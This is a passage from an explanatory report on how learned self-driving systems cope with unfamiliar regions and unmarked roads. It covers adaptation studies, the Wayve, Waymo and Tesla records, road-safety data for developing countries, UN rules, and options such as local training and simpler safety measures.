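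| District | Path error before | Path error after | Path error recovery | Collisions before | Collisions after | Collision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 10% | 0.51% | 0.47% | 8% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 36% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 46% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21% | 0.10% | 0.06% | 44% |

Adaptation helped in every district, but even the best result left the path error almost half as large again as in Boston.

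The test may also overstate how well the method would work in a self-driving car. A human was driving in these recordings, so the second signal gave the planner information about what a local driver had just done, much as human demonstrations would. When the planner controls the car, the car goes roughly where the planner steers it, so the signal mostly measures how accurately the car followed the plan.

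In a test of another planner, UniAD, with heavy image noise, the position signal alone recovered 20% of the lost path accuracy and the confidence signal only 1%. The confidence signal reversed 19% of the increase in collisions, while the position signal raised the collision rate slightly. Together, the two signals recovered 30% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 35% of the increase in collisions.

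The researchers also ran a small closed-loop test of the method in simulation. Five planners drove ten routes with heavy camera noise, and adaptation raised their driving scores by 4 to 9 points out of 100. However, where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the best one. The test changed only the images, not the roads.

Li and colleagues found that adapting a planner during driving can give useless plans good scores. Their version of TENT, an older technique, reduces the variation among the planner's paths for one scene. The lateral offset fell from 16.0 to 3.4 metres, but the planner produced nearly the same path in every scene. A second technique, which adjusted the network according to its location, achieved an offset of 5.3 metres, but the planned paths covered only 12 metres in eight seconds, compared with 167 metres before.

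In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model without changing its weights. They gave it a written description of the scene, its earlier decisions and a score for each decision. The model chose whether to accelerate, slow down, hold its speed, or change lane to the left or right. In simulated bad weather and dense traffic, it drove more safely and efficiently than with other ways of prompting. Two of the five actions are lane changes, so the method would need different actions on an unmarked road.

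### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

A system that cannot adapt could still slow down, stop or ask for help when a scene is too unfamiliar. One possible warning sign is disagreement among several networks trained on the same recordings. Filos and colleagues also used this disagreement to choose the car's path in their 2020 method, *robust imitative planning*.

Each network gives every candidate path a score, the logarithm of the likelihood that a human driver would take it. The variance of the scores measures disagreement. The planner then chooses the path y* whose lowest score is highest:

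y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

where x is the scene and q_k is the likelihood according to network k. A further term favours paths that end near the goal. A less cautious version uses the average score instead of the lowest. The two versions can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at full speed | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
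| Slowly round the obstacle | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4.0 | −4 | 0 |

Averaging selects driving straight on, because two networks rate it much more likely than the slower path. The worst-case rule selects the slower path, because no network rates it very unlikely. Neither rule helps if all the networks have learned the same shortcut.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving scenes in simulation. It measures detection by the correlation between the networks' disagreement and the car's infractions, recovery by the share of manoeuvres the car completes, and adaptation by how efficiently the planner learns from human corrections. A variant of the method, used for adaptation, requests a human driver's help when disagreement is high. Robust imitative planning did better than the other methods the researchers tested.

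They also tested the method on recorded driving from nuScenes. The worst-case rule reduced the error at the end of the predicted path by about 9% compared with a single network, from 8.22 to 7.45 metres in Boston and from 8.91 to 8.09 metres in Singapore. They used the standard split of the data and did not hold out either city, so this did not test transfer.

A correlation between disagreement and infractions does not show how many dangerous scenes a detector would miss. Suppose the networks disagree strongly before 80 of 100 crashes, and also at 5% of ordinary moments. The detector would miss a fifth of the crashes. If it checks the scene once a second and the car stops at every alarm, the car would stop about every 20 seconds in ordinary traffic. Raising the threshold would reduce needless stops but increase missed crashes.

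The 2026 tests by Li and colleagues suggest that warning signs which work in familiar regions can fail in new ones. Four of their methods for choosing an adapter relied on signals that a detector might also use:

- A classifier identified the four training regions perfectly but assigned nine of the ten scenes from the new suburb to a university campus in Tokyo. It had no way to answer "none of these".
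- The planner's training loss, which other researchers have used as a sign of uncertainty, had little correlation with the actual offset.
- Agreement among five paths from the same planner favoured small movements over good ones.
- A method called *conformal prediction* set a margin of error from familiar scenes. Such a margin is reliable only if new scenes are statistically similar to the old ones, and a test showed that they were not. With a limit of 5 metres, the method rejected every scene in all three new places, so it could not separate the scenes that the planner could handle from those that it could not.

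The researchers used these signals to choose an adapter, not to stop a car, so the results do not include a miss rate. But a signal that is only weakly related to the size of the error would also be a poor alarm.

Test-time adaptation partly avoids the problem because it runs all the time. Even on undistorted images from familiar cities, it reduced path errors by about 2% on average. Its developers leave to future work the question of when a system should start, pause or resume adapting.

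### How many trials included roads without lanes

None of these six studies set out to test a road without lanes. NOMAD used nuPlan's lane maps, the prompting study described roads with numbered lanes, and even the park in Aichi had mapped lanes. RoCA and test-time adaptation were tried on the streets of Boston and Singapore. Some of those streets may have had worn or missing paint, but the results do not separate them from the rest. Robust imitative planning used the same two cities and a simulator.

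Two studies outside this group come closer. Local training helped UniDriveVLA with the motorcycle traffic in *MotoVerse*, but the model never drove. UnsDrive was trained on simulated mine roads from the start, rather than first on city roads.

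## Self-driving systems observed on public roads

Companies have driven learned systems on more kinds of road than researchers have tested, including some without painted lines or paving. They seldom publish how often a human driver had to take over, so outsiders rely heavily on recalls, official investigations and videos.

Recall reports and investigations are the most dependable accounts of individual failures, because US regulations require manufacturers to report safety defects and federal investigators can ask for a company's records. However, these documents cover only failures. Company reports mostly describe successes, and a driver's video shows a single event. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the distance driven, and few public sources give both.

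### NVIDIA's system of 2016

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described a network built at the chipmaker NVIDIA that turned images from a single front camera into steering commands. They reported that it learned to drive on local roads with or without lane markings and also worked in car parks and on unpaved roads.

The network's training data, about 72 hours of driving recorded mostly in central New Jersey, included unmarked two-lane roads and unpaved roads. The paper is therefore evidence that a network can learn to steer without lane markings if its training includes roads that lack them. It does not show that a network trained only on marked streets could do the same.

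To train the network to recover from drift, the researchers recorded the road from off-centre positions with extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, and used software to shift and rotate the images further. They paired each altered image with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The software treated all ground as flat, which is more accurate for a street than for a track beside a ditch.

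Before the road tests, the researchers scored the network in a simulator made from video of about 100 miles (160 km) of New Jersey driving. An intervention occurred whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. They assumed that a real one would take six seconds, and calculated

autonomy = (1 − 6n / t) × 100

where n is the number of interventions and t is the length of the drive in seconds. Ten interventions in ten minutes would give 90%.

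"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" reports that its network steered for about 98% of the time on a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, not counting lane changes or turns from one road to another. On 10 miles of divided highway, nobody had to intervene. If each takeover on the typical drive lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. That was still a large advance on an earlier project, DAVE, whose small radio-controlled car crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

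Bojarski and colleagues give no separate score for unmarked or unpaved roads. Their evidence for unpaved roads is a picture of the network's internal activity, in which the outline of a dirt road is clearly visible. When the network was given a photograph of a forest, its activity was mostly noise. The network could therefore detect the edges of that dirt road, but the picture does not show how well it steered between them.

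In a follow-up study, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) traced which parts of an image most influenced the network's steering. These included lane markings, road edges, other cars and roadside bushes. So a steering network does not have to depend on lane markings, at least when some of its training roads have none. Bushes are a less dependable cue, because they line many roads in New Jersey but elsewhere may grow beyond a ditch or in the middle of a track.

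### Wayve's drives in more than 500 cities

The strongest current case for generalisation comes from Wayve. When announcing $1.2 billion in new funding, the company said it had driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan within a single year (Wayve, 2026).

According to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), the company covered the first 90 cities in 90 days, using the same model in all of them without HD maps, retraining or region-specific rules. A human supervised every drive. The company's own fleet had collected training data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and other fleets had contributed smaller amounts from elsewhere. The city counts below are calculated from Wayve's percentages.

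| Training data from the city | Share of the 90 cities | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 13 |
| A little, from partners | 47% | 42 |
| The rest, mostly places where Wayve's test cars had already driven | 39% | 35 |

Wayve uses "zero-shot" to mean that nobody tuned the model for the city. Only the first row is zero-shot in the usual, stricter sense. If the same share held for all 500 cities, about 70 would meet the stricter definition.

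Some of those cities may also have resembled places where the model had trained. Fabris's slides for Wayve give Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities with no training data. Minato is a ward of central Tokyo, so the model had probably trained on similar streets a few kilometres away, with the same signs, paint and driving habits. Varese is the better test because the nearest place where Wayve's own fleet collected data was Stuttgart, across the Alps.

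By June 2025 the cars had driven for more than 10,000 hours, about half of them in dense urban areas. That averages about 110 hours per city, far more than a short demonstration would need. But Wayve's written account does not include an intervention rate, so it is unclear whether the supervising drivers took over once a day or once every few minutes. Nor does it compare driving in the roughly 13 cities without training data with driving in the others, which would have been the most direct measure of how much domain shift matters.

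An earlier test suggests that local data still helped. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's model approached its British performance in the United States after 500 hours of additional American data, so it must have done worse there at first. But 500 hours is less than half the size of the nuPlan collection, and one might have expected a move between countries that drive on opposite sides of the road to require far more. This fits the theoretical argument that a model trained on varied data has less to learn in each new place.

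Wayve mentions in passing that its cars drove on "tractor trails in rural Italy", along with hairpin bends in the Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama. The tractor trails are the most relevant detail for unstructured roads, since they probably lack lane markings and signals, and perhaps paving. Wayve's text does not include the distance driven on such trails or how often a supervisor took over there. None of the 500 cities are in South Asia, Africa or South America, so the drives hardly test traffic in which vehicles fill every gap regardless of lane markings.

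### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its recent failures on freeways occurred where road crews had closed some of the lanes. The roads were paved and clearly marked, and they were in areas where Waymo's cars drove regularly.

Two recalls in 2026 covered these failures. Waymo gives its own account of the first five months' events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Rivers (2026) reports the later events in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

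| Date in 2026 | Place | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned works |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 | Entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | Apparently Highway 101, south of San Francisco | 3 | Entered an active construction zone |

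The 12 incidents happened on two days, five on one and seven on the other. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers vary. The incidents may therefore reflect only a few closures that the system could not handle, and are weaker evidence of a general problem than 12 unrelated ones would be. Clustered incidents are also more dangerous for the workers, because when one car makes a mistake at a closure, the next car is more likely to make it too.

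Waymo said that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It said that in the Bay Area the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

More images of cones and signs may help if a car fails to recognise a closure, but if it recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, the fault lies in how the planner weighs one danger against another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on an earlier Waymo recall, describes a clearer example of a planning fault. On faster roads, the cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. This is the recalled Waymo fault most like a problem on an unpaved road, where a driver also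 has to judge whether the vehicle can cross the surface ahead.

Waymo began updating its software on 16 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ability to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all the affected cars by 29 June.

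Eleven more incidents followed in the 40 days from 1 October, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. This small drop is only a rough measure of improvement. Waymo mentions "other events" in the spring that it does not list, its cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, and nobody outside the company knows how many closures they passed correctly. The later incidents show that the update did not cover every kind of closure.

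The day after the Highway 101 incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another Bay Area freeway. According to Rivers, it briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and its complaint that the latest construction-zone incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

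Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year.

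Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two further recalls on 20 November, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. One was for closed freeway lanes, and by the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. This in effect narrowed the system's operational design domain instead of teaching the system to handle all of it.

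The other recall was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault with new software. Police signals are more standardized and easier to notice than the gestures drivers use at a junction without signs, so the fault suggests that the cars may also struggle on such roads. It is little evidence of how often they would misread an ordinary driver's wave.

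These incidents resemble the simulated work zones in *Dash2Sim*, where planners often stayed in lanes that road works had closed. The recall report does not explain how Waymo's planner used its stored map, so the cause may have been different. Road works are common, and Waymo must have had many examples of them. The failures are therefore closer to rare events, or to layouts missing from the training data, than to a shift to a new domain. They show that a system can fail when the usual guidance on a familiar road becomes misleading, even in a fleet that by Waymo's own count has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A gravel road poses a different problem because it has no such guidance to begin with.

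### US investigations of Tesla

Waymo chooses the roads where its taxis drive. Tesla sells driver assistance to private owners, who choose their own roads and must supervise the system. Tesla's record may therefore be more informative about unusual roads, but it is harder to interpret because crashes also depend on whether the driver prevents them.

The fatal crash of a Tesla in Mountain View, California, in 2018 is the official case closest to missing lane markings. The car was using Autopilot, which combined lane keeping with speed control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that, because of its limitations, Autopilot steered the car into a *gore area*, the triangle of paved ground between a freeway and a lane that splits off from it. The NTSB also blamed the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to distraction.

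Lines run along both sides of a gore area, so a system that steers between lines could take it for a lane, particularly if the paint on one side is worn. About six seconds before the crash, the car steered left towards the median. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that faded paint along the left-hand lane may have caused this, but that the board's staff could not say for sure. The crash had damaged the car's computer so badly that they had no video from its camera.

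GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that Tesla later changed its software to recognise poor and faded markings better. The change suggests that Tesla saw room for improvement, but not that worn paint caused this crash. Besides the lane-keeping error, the car gave no collision warning, its emergency braking did not activate, and the driver did not brake or steer away.

Newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, or FSD, which handles city streets as well as freeways but still requires a driver's attention. The investigation in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and began with reports that FSD had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Neowin's *Regulators investigate Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' for traffic rule violations* adds that some cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines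 or went straight from turn-only lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the road layout there can repeatedly trigger the same fault.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA says it will assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. These were present in the reported incidents, so the investigation concerns whether FSD responds correctly to them, not how it drives without them. If FSD failed on a dirt road, an investigator would need to know how often it fails on ordinary streets before attributing the failure to the unpaved surface.

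Rail crossings, which the investigation also covers, pose a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers described problems to NBC News and that four of them supplied videos. NBC found seven more online. More recently, Lambert's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) relays a driver's account that a car running recent software (version 14.3.7) failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train.

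A dozen or so reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because drivers have little reason to post videos of cars that stopped correctly. An active crossing also has its own warning signals, and encountering one is a rare event within a familiar domain rather than a domain shift.

A third investigation is more closely related to domain shift. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining crashes that happened while FSD was driving in reduced visibility. By the time NHTSA moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

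The suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' view has become worse and does not warn the driver properly. A driver who receives no warning has no particular reason to take over, so the system keeps driving outside the conditions in which it works. Dust behind a lorry on a dry, unpaved road could produce the same situation. But NHTSA has not finished its analysis, and none of its Tesla cases described here is about unpaved roads. That may reflect where Americans use the system and report crashes, rather than how well it drives on gravel.

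### India and Pakistan

There is much less public evidence from South Asia. Two Indian companies, Swaayatt Robots in Bhopal and Minus Zero in Bengaluru, have released videos of their vehicles driving themselves in Indian traffic. Such a video shows that a system got through a difficult street at least once, but not how many attempts failed. Even perfect driving in India would not test domain shift if the system was developed on Indian roads.

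In late summer 2026, a student-built "driverless" car hit a police van in Islamabad, Pakistan's capital, while a reporter in the car was filming an interview about it. The reporter tried to pull the handbrake. In an early account, *Pakistan'da yerli sürücüsüz araç denemesi hayal kırıklığıyla sonuçlandı*, Kılıç (2026) reported that the car had gone out of control because its internet connection dropped.

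The student later gave another explanation, which Geo News' *'Driverless car' hits Islamabad Police vehicle. But there's more to it* (2026) reported along with the results of a police inquiry. He said he had been steering the car over the internet with his phone and pressed the left key instead of the right one while getting ready to show the phone to the camera. The police examined the system and attributed the crash to human error. No learned driving policy was choosing the car's path, so neither Islamabad's traffic nor its road markings contributed to the crash.

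## Safety consequences in developing regions

About 1.19 million people die in road crashes each year, 92% of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Health Organization's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Most tests of learned driving systems have taken place in richer countries, and the few public trials in South Asia were reported without failure rates. Governments in the countries where most of these deaths occur therefore have to judge the systems largely on evidence from elsewhere.

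### Road deaths and road quality

DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents* breaks down the world's people, vehicles and road deaths by national income. The middle-income shares of people and vehicles below are 100% minus the shares in the other two rows.

| Countries | People | Motor vehicles | Road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 9% | under 1% | 13% |
| Middle-income | 75% | about 71% | 79% |
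| High-income | 16% | 28% | 8% |

Low-income countries have about three times as many road deaths per person as high-income countries, and at least 45 times as many per vehicle. Official vehicle counts may miss unregistered motorcycles, which would inflate the per-vehicle ratio. WHO estimates that low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles, a smaller share than in this table.

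Pedestrians account for 23% of road deaths worldwide, and riders of motorcycles and other powered two- and three-wheelers account for 21%, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. Cyclists and users of devices such as e-scooters bring the total to 53%. A car that protects only its occupants can do little to prevent these deaths.

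DevelopmentAid reports that high-income countries have 88% of the world's paved roads between cities. That share looks high given the size of China's network, and it may partly reflect which countries supplied data. It also excludes village roads and city streets, and a paved road may still have no painted markings, so the figure is only a rough guide to where unstructured roads are common.

Road death rates alone do not show that missing paint or paving causes the deaths, because WHO also blames speed, failure to wear helmets and seat belts, weak enforcement and slow medical care. Paving can add to the danger because people drive faster on a smooth surface. WHO estimates that each 1% rise in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. If paving a road raised average speed from 40 to 50 km/h, and that relationship held for so large an increase, the risk would more than double unless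 the new road was safer in other ways.

### Where Waymo's miles come from

Waymo has the best safety record for driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (about 437 million km), through June 2026. The cars drove all of those miles in five American metropolitan areas. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, based on Waymo's data.

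| Area | Driverless miles, millions | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The human rates exclude freeways. Waymo adjusted them for where its cars drive most in each area and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

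Independent researchers reached a similar overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes than estimated for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For that wider group, results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's table and one of the smallest in the institute's, so a single city's percentage depends heavily on which crashes researchers count and how they estimate the human rate.

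The 82% also depends partly on how often people crash in these places. Human drivers had more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate was only a fifth higher, which is mildly encouraging for regions where people crash often. But the five areas have similar paving, lane markings and signals, so the comparison does not show what would happen where these are missing. Waymo advises against comparing its cars even with the American national average, because crash rates vary so much by place. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars have driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped.

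Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than expected of human drivers, and 82% fewer involving motorcycles. The motorcycle figure is based on 8 crashes, compared with 43 expected of human drivers. Those 43 are only about 4% of all injury crashes expected of human drivers in the five areas, so the cars have had little exposure to streets where motorcycles fill the gaps between other vehicles.

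Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions of the system drove many of the recorded miles.

### How the mix of roads changes the crash rate

A system's average crash rate depends on where it drives. If w is the share of its distance on marked roads, then

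average rate = w × (rate on marked roads) + (1 − w) × (rate on unmarked roads)

The following rates are invented to illustrate this. They are in crashes per million km.

| | Marked roads | Unmarked roads | Region A: 95% marked, 5% unmarked | Region B: 40% marked, 60% unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 0.5 | 5 | 0.725 | 3.2 |
| Human drivers | 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The system has 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in region A but the same number in region B, although the system and the drivers are the same in both. This would be hard to predict from region A's figures. Unmarked roads account for a third of the system's crashes there, but anyone who looked only at the average of 0.725 would miss this.

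A company that has never driven on unmarked roads has no rate for them to put in the second column. Even if it had one, the calculation would assume that each kind of road is equally dangerous in both regions, but a marked avenue in Dhaka carries different traffic from one in Phoenix.

The same numbers show why an operational design domain is useful. If the system drove only on region B's marked roads and a person drove on the rest, the average would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.6, which is better than either driving alone. This works only if the system recognises where the marked road ends and the person is ready to take over.

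### How far a new region would have to test

A regulator could ask for a driving record from the region itself and use the *rule of three* to judge how much a crash-free record proves. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per million km, the chance of driving D million km without one is e^(−rD), which falls to 5% when rD is about 3. After D million km without a crash, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/D per million km.

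The table applies the rule to a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day. The third rate is human drivers' rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Waymo's five areas. The other rates are illustrative.

| Rate to rule out, per million km | Distance needed without a crash | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 million km | 75 days |
| 0.5 | 6 million km | 300 days |
| 0.13 | 23 million km | 3 years |
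| 0.01 (one fatal crash per 100 million km) | 300 million km | 41 years |

A company could show fairly quickly that its cars have fewer minor crashes than local drivers, but with a small fleet it would need decades to show that the cars cause fewer deaths.

Even a good system may fail such a test, since one whose true crash rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without a crash. Regulators could allow one crash and require more distance, which changes the 3 in the rule to 4.7. A major software change weakens the case for counting earlier kilometres. Crashes may also not be independent, as when several Waymo cars made the same mistake at one closure. Kilometres in which a supervising driver prevented a crash should not count as crash-free.

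A regulator also needs to know the distance driven on each kind of road, because a million kilometres on a region's new highways would reveal very little about safety on its village roads. American regulators do not require companies to report even the total distance. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, but its competitors do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

### What the UN rules require

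In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, adopting the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1998 agreement, the rules are a template that each country may write into its own law.

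The binding version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that Nigeria was the only African country to vote for the template and that Tunisia abstained. The record lists no vote by India, but India could still base national rules on the template (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

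Manufacturers must define the operational design domain of their system. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the description must cover:

- geographic limits
- road type, road condition and speed limits
- weather and lighting
- other road users and the traffic context.

The manufacturer then submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk within that domain. The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no numerical limit on crashes. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in use and report serious events.

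A manufacturer can meet these requirements by listing only paved roads with visible lane markings. That would protect people on gravel roads from a system that cannot drive there, but would give the manufacturer no reason to build one that can.

Traffic behaviour is harder to specify in a design domain than paving. Two cities may have the same road types, vehicles and traffic laws, while drivers in only one of them keep to their lanes. An April 2026 proposal to amend the UN's guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), notes that the design domain includes no definition of traffic behaviour and would add the term to a passage on traffic laws in the guidance on safety cases. The draft rules do describe animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and this coverage matters more on Indian roads than on most American ones.

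The new rules do not cover driver assistance, the technology that most people in poorer countries are likely to encounter first. The International Energy Agency expects robotaxis in only 40 to 80 major cities by 2035, CTV News reports, but a private owner can drive a car with lane keeping and emergency braking anywhere. Separate UN rules, published in the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, cover assistance that steers and controls speed. Under these rules, such systems support but do not replace the driver, so the driver has to notice when the road no longer suits the system.

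### India's radar decision

India recorded more than 177,000 road deaths in 2024, according to government figures in Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*. In June 2026 the government removed the licence requirement for car radar in the 77–81 GHz band and for the 5.9 GHz equipment that vehicles use to communicate with one another and with roadside units. The decision does not require cars to have this hardware, but manufacturers can now sell the same hardware in India as in Europe and the United States, which should lower its cost.

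Radar-assisted emergency braking may suit unmarked roads better than lane keeping does, because radar can measure the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead without lane paint. But hardware that is legal in India may still run software tuned for traffic elsewhere. Vehicle communication can warn of a lorry braking round a blind corner if the lorry has a transmitter, but not of a cow, a bicycle or an older lorry without one.

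### False alarms and misplaced trust

Software that treats close passing as danger could sound an alarm constantly on a crowded street. Suppose a collision warning detects 90% of dangerous moments. The figures below, also invented, are per 1,000 km.

| | Marked suburban road | Crowded market street |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments | 1 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 0.9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 200 |
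| Share of alarms that are correct | 31% | 4% |

The warning detects ten times as many dangers in the market, but the driver there hears about 22 false alarms for each correct one. Many drivers would switch it off, and might leave it off on the highway too. Automatic braking may also cause crashes, because the motorcycle behind may hit a car that stops suddenly for no reason. Al Maruf and colleagues tested several models on Bangladeshi street scenes, and one marked every image as an immediate risk, which would make it useless as an alarm.

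A less sensitive system gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and drivers may come to rely on it when it stays quiet. IIHS warns that supervising partial automation is monotonous and tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A driver who has used lane keeping for an hour on a well-painted highway may be least prepared to take over when the paint ends. Reimer argues that companies would earn better-founded trust by being open about what their cars cannot do. For driver assistance, that would mean telling buyers which local roads the manufacturer has tested, instead of only telling them to stay alert.

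### Roads, local training or simpler protection

Governments with limited money could pay first for marking and mapping the roads. Better roads help every driver, including those in old lorries with no electronics, and lane-keeping systems could follow the new lines. WHO recommends footpaths, cycle lanes and safe crossings whatever vehicles use the road.

Paint wears off, and maps need updating. Gravel roads cannot hold paint at all. Markings also do little if traffic ignores them, and WHO warns that people are unlikely to obey traffic laws that nobody enforces. Many of the Indian roads that Varma and colleagues photographed had lane markings that did not match the lanes of traffic. Adding footpaths and crossings seems a better reason to rebuild a road than making it easier for a camera to interpret.

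Another option is to train systems on data from local roads. Local data more than doubled UniDriveVLA's accuracy on Indian motorcycle clips, a larger gain than most other remedies have achieved. The Core's *Self-Driving Cars*, from around 2024, describes Flow Pilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that began as a college project in 2021. Its developers had collected data from about 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving and were using it to build driver assistance for Indian conditions. One founder says that products from companies such as Israel's Mobileye, by contrast, are designed mainly for structured roads. However, Flow Pilot still worked only on highways.

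Local training has two weaknesses that more recordings will not necessarily fix. A system trained by imitation copies local drivers, so in a place with many crashes it may also copy some of the habits that cause them. One country can also contain several domains. When a network trained on laser scans from a semi-urban part of India was tested in a Bhopal market, its score fell by half, so training a system in India would be a poor guarantee of its safety throughout the country.

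Commercial incentives may not favour local users either. The founder of Swaayatt Robots told The Core that the company was validating its technology in India in order to sell it abroad. Drivers' wages in India are low, which reduces demand for a car that replaces the driver. The transport minister also repeatedly said that he would not allow driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs.

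The third option is to start with simpler protection. WHO lists front and side impact standards, airbags, seat belts and electronic stability control, which helps keep a car from skidding out of a turn. Seat belts can halve car occupants' risk of death, and a correctly worn helmet can cut a rider's risk of dying in a crash to less than a sixth of what it would be without one. None of these measures depends on a network recognising the road, so domain shift does not prevent their introduction.

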